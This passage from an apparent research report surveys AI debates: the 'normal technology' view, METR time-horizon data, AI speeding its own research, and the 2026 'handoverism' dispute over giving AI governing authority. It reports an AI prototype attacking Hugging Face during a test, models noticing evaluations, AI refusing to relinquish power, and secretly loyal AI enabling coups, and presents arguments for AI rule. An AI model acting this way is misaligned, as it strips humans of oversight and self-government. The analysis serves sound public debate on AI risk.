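Proponents of the normal-technology view recommend resilience, which means building many separate defences, such as faster software repairs, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The main alternative is nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands through licences or limits on openly available models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint and fails if one model leaks. Resilience also puts defences where the relevant information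 is. A request for a friendly email to an accountant doesn't reveal whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster, but a mail filter can check the link and the sender's address.

This is good advice for harms a society can survive and learn from, but it is less convincing for harms nobody recovers from, which are the ones that worry people who want restrictions.

In their latest statements, Narayanan and Kapoor concede more to the other side than the word "normal" suggests. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026 that the framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation, STABL, to study such questions. They expect capabilities to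 keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will hold back AI's effects on society.

Kapoor and colleagues now argue against two groups. Many heads of AI companies, and even some of the industry's strongest critics, assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Others believe existing professions and procedures must not change. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials will still take years. They want to know how to make the trials faster too.

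The replies mostly dispute the inference from "slow" to "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, which shares some of the policy conclusions of the "normal technology" view, calls the inference a non sequitur because effects can start gradually and still end up unlike anything before. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do. People who like AI much less also object, including Watters (2026), who rejects calling it normal at all in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators.

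The cases in this report give mixed support to the view that AI is a normal technology. The government adopted Robodebt quickly because it wanted the savings and removed its own safeguards, which shows that limits on the speed of adoption are partly political choices. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with this view. It came from an internal prototype during a test, before there was any product to adopt, so slow adoption gave no protection. Hugging Face did show resilience, however, by detecting and stopping the intrusion itself.

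### METR's time horizons

The most quoted evidence that AI is improving fast comes from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives AI agents the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the agent should succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon would finish about half the tasks that take an expert two hours, though the agent itself might need ten minutes.

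METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) reported that the horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

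The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

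Sceptics mainly object to the choice of tasks used to measure AI progress. Developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can check the answer, so models improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to test. Much important work, such as choosing what to research next, has no answer that a computer can check. METR has started to test this kind of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, the best models are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when a year ago they were "clearly below" it. In a separate test, Kapoor and colleagues had agents write AI research papers, which expert reviewers rejected without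 hesitation.

AI's record on real work also looks less impressive. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished the company's research tasks without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Inside OpenAI, agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person an afternoon. Using a stricter standard of 80 per cent success, Naam (2026) found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that estimates of task length based on METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own records implied, and 41 times as long as Google's. A METR-based estimate of ten hours would therefore correspond to about 18 minutes based on OpenAI's records.

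Naam's comparison is rough, because he derived the METR-style figures from a broader index of test scores, and some of the tasks people give agents at work may be impossible. But the stricter standard is right for many purposes, since a benefits agency, for example, could not use a system that got half its decisions wrong.

The same records also give reason not to be complacent. In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. METR's tests probably overstate what AI can do in an ordinary office, but both sets of figures are rising quickly.

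### What businesses have gained

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI should advance quickly in the laboratory but change things slowly elsewhere, and so far it largely has. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees use AI for work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent use it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a conference of historians that people were adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable, and that it was even boring.

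AI should show its value first in programming. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. With gains of this size, a team that made 100 changes and ten releases a month would make 280 changes and 13 releases. Something other than writing code must be holding the team back, perhaps testing or deciding what customers want.

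Narayanan and Kapoor's argument predicts this pattern. It may not last, since companies may still be learning to use the extra code. Each release may also contain more improvements than it used to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) reports that one firm ordered its 802 developers to double their output with AI. They did, and colleagues later undid no larger a share of the changes than before. An agent that could also test the software and talk to customers would remove more of the bottleneck.

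Figures like these are much better evidence about jobs than about safety, because a laboratory could lose control of an AI agent even if companies found AI useless for accounting. The Knight First Amendment Institute's follow-up acknowledges that many readers, including the journalist Derek Thompson, accept the framework for economics but not for catastrophic risk.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

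Slow adoption would matter least in AI research, because the inventors and the users are the same people. Narayanan himself allows for this exception.

Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of whether AI is speeding up its own development. In October 2026, the company saw no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

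Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory needs increasing help just to keep a steady pace, and AI may be providing it. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using the term loosely to mean any use of AI in building AI, while forecasters usually mean a loop that gets faster by itself. The company should publish enough data for outsiders to tell.

The evidence from Anthropic points more clearly towards acceleration, but outsiders can check less of it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI had probably caused most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would soon stop it. However, METR's *Independent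 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, for the understandable reason that it might help competitors.

Doubling the pace of AI research once is also different from an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better AI. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

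OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents that can carry out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. People still choose what to study and whether to release a model. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so Narayanan's exception could be tested soon.

### Hype, regulatory capture and distraction

A second group of sceptics looks at who gives the warnings and who benefits from them. Warning that a product might end the world also makes it sound very powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of a language model called GPT-2 because people might misuse it, and the model got far more attention than it otherwise would have. OpenAI released the full version nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. By 2026 much more money was at stake. Anthropic had just had a blockbuster stock market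 launch, according to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America.

The second accusation, made by David Sacks, is regulatory capture. Suppose a law requires audits and resident evaluators that cost $20 million a year. A company with annual sales of $20 billion would spend a thousandth of its revenue to comply, while a start-up with sales of $10 million would have to close. The large company might welcome such a law even if it did nothing for safety. This is a good reason to exempt small developers or to base the rules on a model's abilities, but it is a weaker objection to rules that would also block the large company's training runs.

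The third argument is that the warnings distract from present harms. Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models, has argued with her co-authors that the harms worth regulating come from companies and governments using automated systems now. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), she and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the goal of building a machine that can do everything to a group of futurist ideologies with roots in eugenics. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose, and they prefer narrow systems built for specific tasks. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the discussion of AI that September. In the same month, Donald Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha argues that the fear and the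 hype rely on the same misleading metaphors.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. Their survey experiments, published in 2025, involved more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or disinformation. This does not settle whether the warnings lead lawmakers, whose time is limited, to neglect present harms. The European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk welfare systems in July 2026, as the break-ins made news, but it had proposed the delay the previous year. A stronger objection may be that a regulator for frontier models would do nothing to help the victims of another scheme like Robodebt.

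None of the three accusations shows that the warnings are false. Suppose Carla thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a company's AI is dangerous, and the company then announces that it is. If the company would have said this to impress investors whether or not it was true, she has learned nothing, and her estimate should stay at 10 per cent. If the company was certain to warn of a real danger but had only a 50 per cent chance of inventing one, her estimate should rise to about 18 per cent. A motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but Carla still has to look at the other evidence.

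Many of the warnings also come from people with no AI product to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Bengio is a university researcher. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion before there was an AI industry to promote. MIRI wants governments to ban the product, and Soares has not paid into his retirement account for a decade, which suggests he believes the warning. These people may still want attention, donations or book sales, but so may the sceptics. Sacks is a technology investor, and Narayanan and Kapoor are writing a book, so judging the debate by motives would rule out almost everyone in it.

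### Yann LeCun's technical objections

The most prominent technical sceptic is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." After many years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he left to start a company developing the approach to AI he considers right.

LeCun believes machines will one day surpass people, but he thinks language models will not. In his view, they learn from text, which contains only a small part of what a child learns by seeing and touching things, and they produce one token after another without a proper model of the world to plan with. He proposes a system that learns such a model from video and other sensory data, predicts the results of its possible actions, and chooses among them according to objectives and guardrails that its designers build in.

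Some of his specific predictions have failed. In January 2022 he argued that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it, because no text explains this. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

He also offered a mathematical argument. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer irretrievably off course, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

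(1 − e)ⁿ

Language models now reason over many thousands of tokens and complete tasks that take experts many hours. Under the formula, a model that averaged one error per 1,000 tokens would get a 1,000-token answer right 37 per cent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never. The formula fails because a model can often notice a mistake, go back and try something else. LeCun could fairly answer that checking and searching are closer to planning than to simple prediction, but developers added them to language models without replacing the models.

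In March 2025 he said that scaling up such models could at best produce a system with a gigantic memory that could not invent solutions to new problems. That prediction has also failed, because AI has since proved results that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. These include the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, as Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

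His point about learning from experience has held up better. He often says that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while engineers need enormous amounts of data to train a driverless car. Driverless cars now carry passengers, but they did not learn the way a teenager does. In January 2025 he predicted that something better would replace the current type of language model within three to five years. Nearly two years later, that forecast is still open, and language models are still at the centre of the strongest public systems.

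Even if LeCun is right about language models, that would be only temporary comfort, because he is trying to build machines that plan and act in the physical world. People would then have to hope that his guardrails work, and alignment researchers have long been trying to solve the problem of making such guardrails work.

### What would change each side's mind

The two sides agree on more facts than their slogans suggest. They mostly disagree about whether AI's skill at tasks whose results can be checked will carry over to everything else, and whether anything outside the laboratory will slow AI down enough for people to adapt.

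The case for AI as a normal technology would weaken if expert reviewers began accepting the research papers that agents write for Kapoor and colleagues' tests, especially if the agents chose the topics. It would also weaken if AI clearly beat well-equipped teams of people at forecasting or persuasion, which its proponents predict won't happen. The most serious sign would be AI research that keeps accelerating for a year or two at several companies without a matching increase in chips or staff. A sudden rise in the share of firms reporting profits from AI would count against the claimed speed limits on AI's spread through the economy.

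The case for rapid takeoff would weaken if METR's time horizons kept growing while success on real, messy work levelled off. It would also weaken if Anthropic's acceleration faded once the easy gains were gone, or if companies with excellent AI still had to wait as long as ever for customers, courts and experiments. Better behaviour from more capable agents would be reassuring only if the agents could not tell they were being tested.

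The sceptics' strongest evidence is slow adoption, which is easy to observe every quarter. But evidence that would refute them might appear first inside a few companies, which decide how much of it to publish.

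## The dispute over handing authority to AI by choice

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions decide how much power AI gets. If so, institutions could also choose to give AI most of their own power. In the autumn of 2026, this idea gained a prominent defender and a name, "handoverism", and the heads of the largest AI companies quarreled over it in public.

### The case for handover

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published *Against Against Handover* in October 2026 in answer to people who reject handover outright. He thinks people may be better off with aligned AI in charge. For comparison, people let machines take over a service once the machines do it better, and passengers don't feel that automatic lifts have taken power from them. Governing is arguably a service too, since the state provides safety, roads, courts and pensions. If AI could govern much better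 than politicians and officials, and people had good reason to trust it, they could hand over government in the same way.

People who think this way often point to self-driving cars, as Mills reported in Axios. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and anyone who insists on driving anyway endangers others just to keep control of the car. By the same reasoning, it is irrational, or even unethical, to keep control from an AI that is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters. If an AI health ministry would save 50,000 people a year who would die under human ministers, then in this view anyone who opposes it has to explain why human rule is worth that many lives.

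Critics often confuse handover with successionism, the view that AI should succeed humanity as the ruler of the Earth, even at humanity's expense. Alexander, as summarised in Parekh's *AI: 'Handoverism'* (2026), says that successionists put the machines' future first, while supporters of handover put human interests first but think that aligned AI in positions of control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds handover plausible, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

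Some people do hold the successionist view that AI should replace humanity. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) cites an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that calls humans a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Elon Musk has used the same image. But an argument against successionism does not apply to Alexander's position, because he wants AI to rule for people's benefit.

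### Five models of handover

Alexander describes five versions, which Parekh orders by how much control they give AI. The first four are named after existing institutions or ideas that suggest how each would work.

1. **Kemalist AI.** The Turkish army long saw itself as the guardian of the republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded, and it removed governments that it thought had betrayed his principles. A Kemalist AI would presumably let politicians govern and step in only to protect the constitutional order.
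2. **President Claude.** An AI would hold the highest executive office. If the rest of the constitution stayed in place, a human parliament and human courts could still limit what it did.
3. **Parliament of Angels.** Many benevolent AI systems would deliberate and decide together, perhaps on behalf of different people or values, so no single system would rule.
4. **Night Watchman.** Political philosophers use this name for a state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does nothing else. An AI night watchman would have overwhelming force but leave people to run the rest of their affairs.
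5. **God.** People would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thinks Alexander favours this one.

The night watchman ranks near the top, even though its job is much narrower than a president's, because nobody could overrule a watchman that had all the force, whereas a parliament can impeach a president.

Even the mildest model carries a familiar danger, because the guardian decides when the constitution needs protecting. The Turkish army said it was saving democracy when it took power in 1960. A court set up by the new regime then sentenced the elected prime minister, Adnan Menderes, to death, and he was hanged in 1961.

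On the five-level scale, a Kemalist AI would be at level 4 for constitutional questions, since its rulings would be final, and might have no role in anything else. President Claude could be at level 3 or 4, depending on whether people could overturn its decisions. Only the God model is plainly at level 5 for everything, because people would no longer decide what government was for.

Teslo struggled to find a concrete account of how any of this would work in practice. The most concrete one she knows is *AI 2040*, a proposal by some of the most prominent people in AI safety. The AI safety community formed largely to prevent AI from taking control, but some of its members now see an aligned AI in control as success.

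### The silent consensus

Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI before becoming OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked this kind of thinking in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. In the published version, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), he notes that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. He believes that much of the AI industry privately expects machines to replace people as the main force in society, whether or not its members think this would be good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes his explanation: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable."

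Ball detests this sense of inevitability. He argues that believers in the silent consensus, if told five or ten years ago what AI can do today, would probably have predicted far more unemployment and disempowerment than has occurred. This is a fair point against people who treat displacement as automatic, but it is weaker as a forecast, because the slow adoption that has protected jobs so far could just be postponing the outcome. Ball acknowledges that he could be wrong, and said that many basic principles of liberalism may have to go if companies run entirely by AI start to beat those run by people.

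He also thinks the industry has plenty of plans for technology and almost none for institutions. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) had already said in August that his team's main question was how to restructure free society so that individuals keep their rights and agency. Neither Ball's lecture nor a wish to keep people in charge is enough to answer that question.

Teslo, a scientist and writer, reached a similar diagnosis from conversations. She published her essay on 11 November, three weeks after moving to San Francisco. Someone building AI at one of the large companies told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other possibility after superintelligence, which he thought nobody could now stop. He still considered such rule much better than everyone dying, which was what he feared most.

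Alexander argues that handover could be good, whereas Teslo's acquaintance regards it as the least bad of the outcomes he thinks possible. Someone could rebut the acquaintance by showing that people can still stop superintelligence, or can build it and remain in charge. That would not persuade Alexander, who would still prefer a better ruler.

To Teslo, the promised utopia looks more like a dystopia, because people would be comfortable but have no say in where their civilisation is going. She cannot see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also finds no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another.

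Parekh estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. The estimate seems to come from conversations she says she had with people in and around the companies during her first weeks in the city, so it is weaker evidence than a survey. Someone who asks about handover at parties will tend to hear from people who like discussing it, and "some version" could cover anything from a Kemalist AI to a god. Her essay is better evidence that respected people hold the view openly than of how many people hold it.

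### The Axios report and Amodei's denial

On 25 November the argument became a dispute between companies. Mills, citing people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, reported a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She connected this with remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had told the *New York Times* in February that when lives or safety depend on a decision, people will "really want to turn it over" to AI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a possible economy in which AI systems might distribute resources based on what they thought made sense to reward in people. Mills also described an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, with a vision of a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

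Her article included evidence on the other side. Amodei had said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that he had often advocated human control and that the company trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Rival executives had already criticised the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. At a *New York Times* conference that month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

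Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared the case for handing authority to AI to the old case for autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if an autocrat decided faster. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases about human agency to position themselves while building much the same products as everyone else. Axios stood by its report.

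Some of the dispute comes from the phrase "free will". People under an AI government could still choose whom to marry and what to have for dinner, but they would lose the power to govern themselves collectively. People can give up that power, or have it taken away, and still have free will.

Amodei drew a more useful distinction between AI governing society and AI completing a task end to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He supports much more of the latter, with limits where it threatens severe job losses or where AI helps to build its successors without enough supervision. The distinction is less clear in government than in driving, because many government tasks consist of exercising power over someone. An AI system that refuses a disability claim from Anna, the warehouse worker, has completed a task, but if nobody can change the result, it has also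 governed her. A ministry could automate one such task after another without any of them looking like AI governing society.

Mowshowitz (2026) defended Amodei's denial in *Being Against Handoverism*, saying it was consistent with every public statement by Amodei that he could find. The slide came closest to contradicting it, but it dated from 2023, and Mowshowitz doubted it had gone through full corporate approval. He also thought the report's framing was uncharitable, since everyone who uses an AI agent gives it some power to make decisions. Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher at Anthropic, had separately disavowed the silent consensus.

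In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. One may be co-founder Tom Brown, who, according to Parekh, talked about a "handoff" in a 2025 interview. Williams adds that support for handover is mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has a lot of influence in AI safety.

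Mills's sources described what some employees believe, and Amodei described what he believes, so both could be right. Amodei's denial fits his record on government quite well, but it fits less well with his essay's idea of AI deciding what to reward, because a system that distributes a society's income is governing that society. The companies also had money at stake, since Anthropic had sold shares to the public that month and its competitors gained if people thought of it as the company that wanted a machine god.

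### Whether anyone could verify alignment

Alexander's strongest model requires that people first determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could. The tests of 2026 support her, since the newest models often consider whether they are being tested, which makes them hard to assess.

Tests could not rule out rare failures even if the AI never recognised that it was being tested. Suppose a system passes 10,000 independent tests without failing. By a standard statistical rule, people can then be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. If it makes a million government decisions a day, that allows up to about 300 failures a day. This would be a great improvement on most governments if the failures were wrongly refused pensions, but not if one of them was a decision never to give up power. The calculation also assumes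 that the AI behaves the same way in office as it did in the tests, whereas MIRI expects gaining office to affect its behaviour.

A better method would let inspectors read a system's aims from its internal workings, without relying on its behaviour. Researchers have made progress but cannot yet do this reliably for today's models. A superintelligence would presumably be harder to read. People might then need other AI systems to do the checking, and would have to trust those.

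It also matters who verifies the AI. The company that built it would profit from a favourable verdict, and a head of state might welcome an AI aligned with his or her own interests. Even an honest inspector might miss a secret loyalty of the kind described in *AI-Enabled Coups*. In announcing that work, Davidson and colleagues point out that the danger differs little from an ordinary AI takeover, in which a misaligned AI seizes power for itself. In a coup, the AI seizes power for the small group that controls it. Handing authority to the wrong AI could accomplish either without violence.

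Alexander can reply that he only said what people should do if they knew the AI was aligned. That is a legitimate philosophical claim, and people's lack of that knowledge does not refute it. But it gives little guidance to a government that will have to decide based on a test report.

### Whether people could take power back

A country could treat handing authority to AI as an experiment if it could cancel after five bad years, but if it could never cancel, it would need to be right the first time. Alexander's models differ greatly in whether people could take that authority back. An AI that governed like a president could have a fixed term, whereas people could remove one that ruled like a god only if it agreed to leave.

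An aligned AI would probably keep a promise to give up its authority if people really wanted it to. People would need that promise most if the AI turned out to be misaligned, but then it would have no reason to keep it, and it may command whatever force could have removed it.

Giving authority to an AI with the right aims may not be enough either, because its software would eventually be replaced. If each new version has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the previous version's aims, the chance that the original aims survive 50 replacements is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. An AI that cared about its aims would try hard to preserve them and might do far better than 99 per cent, but people would then be relying on the AI to check itself.

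To be able to take authority back, people would need some power that did not depend on the AI, such as courts, soldiers and officials able to work without it. Officials lose skills they never use, a problem that exists in a milder form in aviation. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often because heavy use of autopilots could weaken their skills. A government might reserve a tenth of its cases for human officials to keep them in practice. This would be slower and would produce some worse decisions, and under the argument for handover, both are reasons to give the AI those cases too.

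A referendum would help a lot to establish consent, but it would not settle the matter, though supporters could say it does, because a majority of today's voters would be deciding for the minority and for everyone born later. John Stuart Mill, a prominent defender of individual liberty, thought that people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery, because that free choice ends all later ones. A vote for the God model raises the same problem, unlike a vote for an AI president with a four-year term, and most of the risk would fall on people not yet born.

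### Who would set the aims

The comparison with services works well when everyone agrees what the service is for, as with a lift that takes passengers to their floor. But the public disagrees about what the state should do, and settling that disagreement is a large part of the state's work.

An AI that tried to give people what they want would need a rule for combining their preferences, even if it knew those preferences better than any pollster. The choice of rule can decide the outcome. Suppose a country has money for pensions, schools or a tax cut, and its people rank them as follows.

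| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Pensions | Schools | Tax cut |
| 35% | Tax cut | Schools | Pensions |
| 25% | Schools | Tax cut | Pensions |

If the AI counts only first choices, pensions win. If it eliminates the least popular first choice and holds a run-off, schools drop out and the tax cut beats pensions by 60 to 40. If it compares the options in pairs, schools win, beating pensions by 60 to 40 and the tax cut by 65 to 35. The AI has perfect information in all three cases. More intelligence does not reveal which rule is fair, or whether a strong preference should count for more than a weak one.

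A supporter of handover could reasonably respond that human governments also use an arbitrary rule, usually one that suits the party that introduced it. A benevolent AI might pick a better rule, or negotiate a package that nearly everyone prefers. But that would be an argument for level 2, where the AI proposes voting rules and budgets and a parliament accepts or rejects them. This would provide much of the benefit.

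Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI will ever fully replace people in administration. Their essay in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* argues that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, people will still shape the aims of an officially automated state, and handing over authority to AI might mostly hide who those people are.

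### Whether self-rule matters apart from results

Some philosophers would deny that a governing AI had legitimacy even if it were aligned, people could dismiss it, and it pursued aims that most of them shared. Legitimacy here means the right to rule, as distinct from the ability to rule well.

The case for rule by experts is at least as old as Plato, who compared a democratic city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm though none of them has studied navigation. David Estlund gave the best-known modern reply in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to make everyone else do it. A nutritionist may know what her neighbour ought to eat, but she is only entitled to advise him, not to control his diet. Estlund argues that a ruler's authority needs a justification that every reasonable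 point of view could accept, and reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are.

Superintelligence would weaken part of this reply. It would be hard to dispute the competence of a system that had beaten every human at every test of judgement for 20 years, whereas people can always dispute which professors are wise. They could still reasonably dispute whether the system was aligned and what counted as governing well, so Estlund's objection survives in a narrower form. He also thinks democratic decisions have authority partly because democracy tends to do better than chance, as a jury does. A performance gap of 50,000 lives a year is large, but it is an open question how large the gap would have to be to defeat his argument.

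The philosopher John Danaher extended the argument from experts to algorithms in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). In his view, a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it. Algorithms may reach better decisions by reasoning that nobody can follow. As they improve, the case for relying on them grows stronger, and fewer procedures remain in which people can meaningfully participate. Danaher considered whether people could resist algorithms, by keeping them out of some decisions, or accommodate them, for example by improving human abilities or working in partnership with the machines. He doubted that either response would work without sacrificing other things people value.

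Danaher wrote before chatbots, which can explain a decision in plain language and answer unlimited questions about it. Most ministries explain their decisions less fully. But a chatbot's clear explanation may not give the real reason for a decision, and people who could not have worked out the decision themselves often cannot tell. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a world in which nobody understands finance, politics or science any more. People in such a world might keep all their formal powers but not know how to use them.

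Philosophers who judge governments only by results see no inherent loss in handing authority to AI. Richard Arneson, for instance, defends democracy purely as a means to good outcomes, so he would have no objection in principle to a better means. One voter among 50 million also has almost no influence over who governs, and an AI that consulted every citizen for an hour a month might give each of them more of a hearing than an election does. But a person can be heard without having the power to decide, as children with kind parents are, and most adults would not want to return to that position.

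Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, gives an everyday example of the difference between getting a result and achieving it oneself. A friend asked Claude to improve the record for a computer-assisted run through an old Pokémon game, and after a couple of days of prompts he had a world record in a game he had never run. The result was better than anything he could have produced, but it was hardly his achievement. People who care about self-government for its own sake feel something similar about a well-run country that its citizens had no part in running. The two sides may simply have different values when weighing that feeling against many lives.

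Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. An AI ruler could make a decision but could not answer for it as a minister can, by losing office or going to prison. If the law treated it as a person, the people who had built and installed it could blame it when something went wrong. The Pope's objection applies even if AI decides well, though his position requires somebody with enough time and authority to oversee it. He also said that many of the ethical principles are already known and that the world lacks institutions to apply them.

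### Mowshowitz's challenge

Mowshowitz does not want a handover, but he argues that every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. He believes most AI companies know that handover is unpopular and a poor solution but have nothing better, so they talk about democracy and hope that wiser AI will work something out.

Competition is the main reason to expect instability, as it is in gradual disempowerment. A country that kept people in charge might have to copy a rival that handed authority to AI. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, says it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but that betting on machines has been the best predictor of success for decades. He thinks an organisation ends up giving more of itself to machines, whatever it originally wanted. People who wanted to keep control could then lose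 it without anyone deciding to hand it over.

One reply is to have many AI systems instead of one. Parekh expects billions of AIs working for eight billion people, with no single system in charge. This would spread power more widely and make a single misaligned system less dangerous, but it would not remove the competitive pressure to hand over authority. If each person's AI earns more when its owner interferes less, people who interfere will lose money to those who don't, and eight billion people each giving up a little control could together give up a great deal. The plan also depends on who owns the systems and the chips they run on, which is currently a handful of companies.

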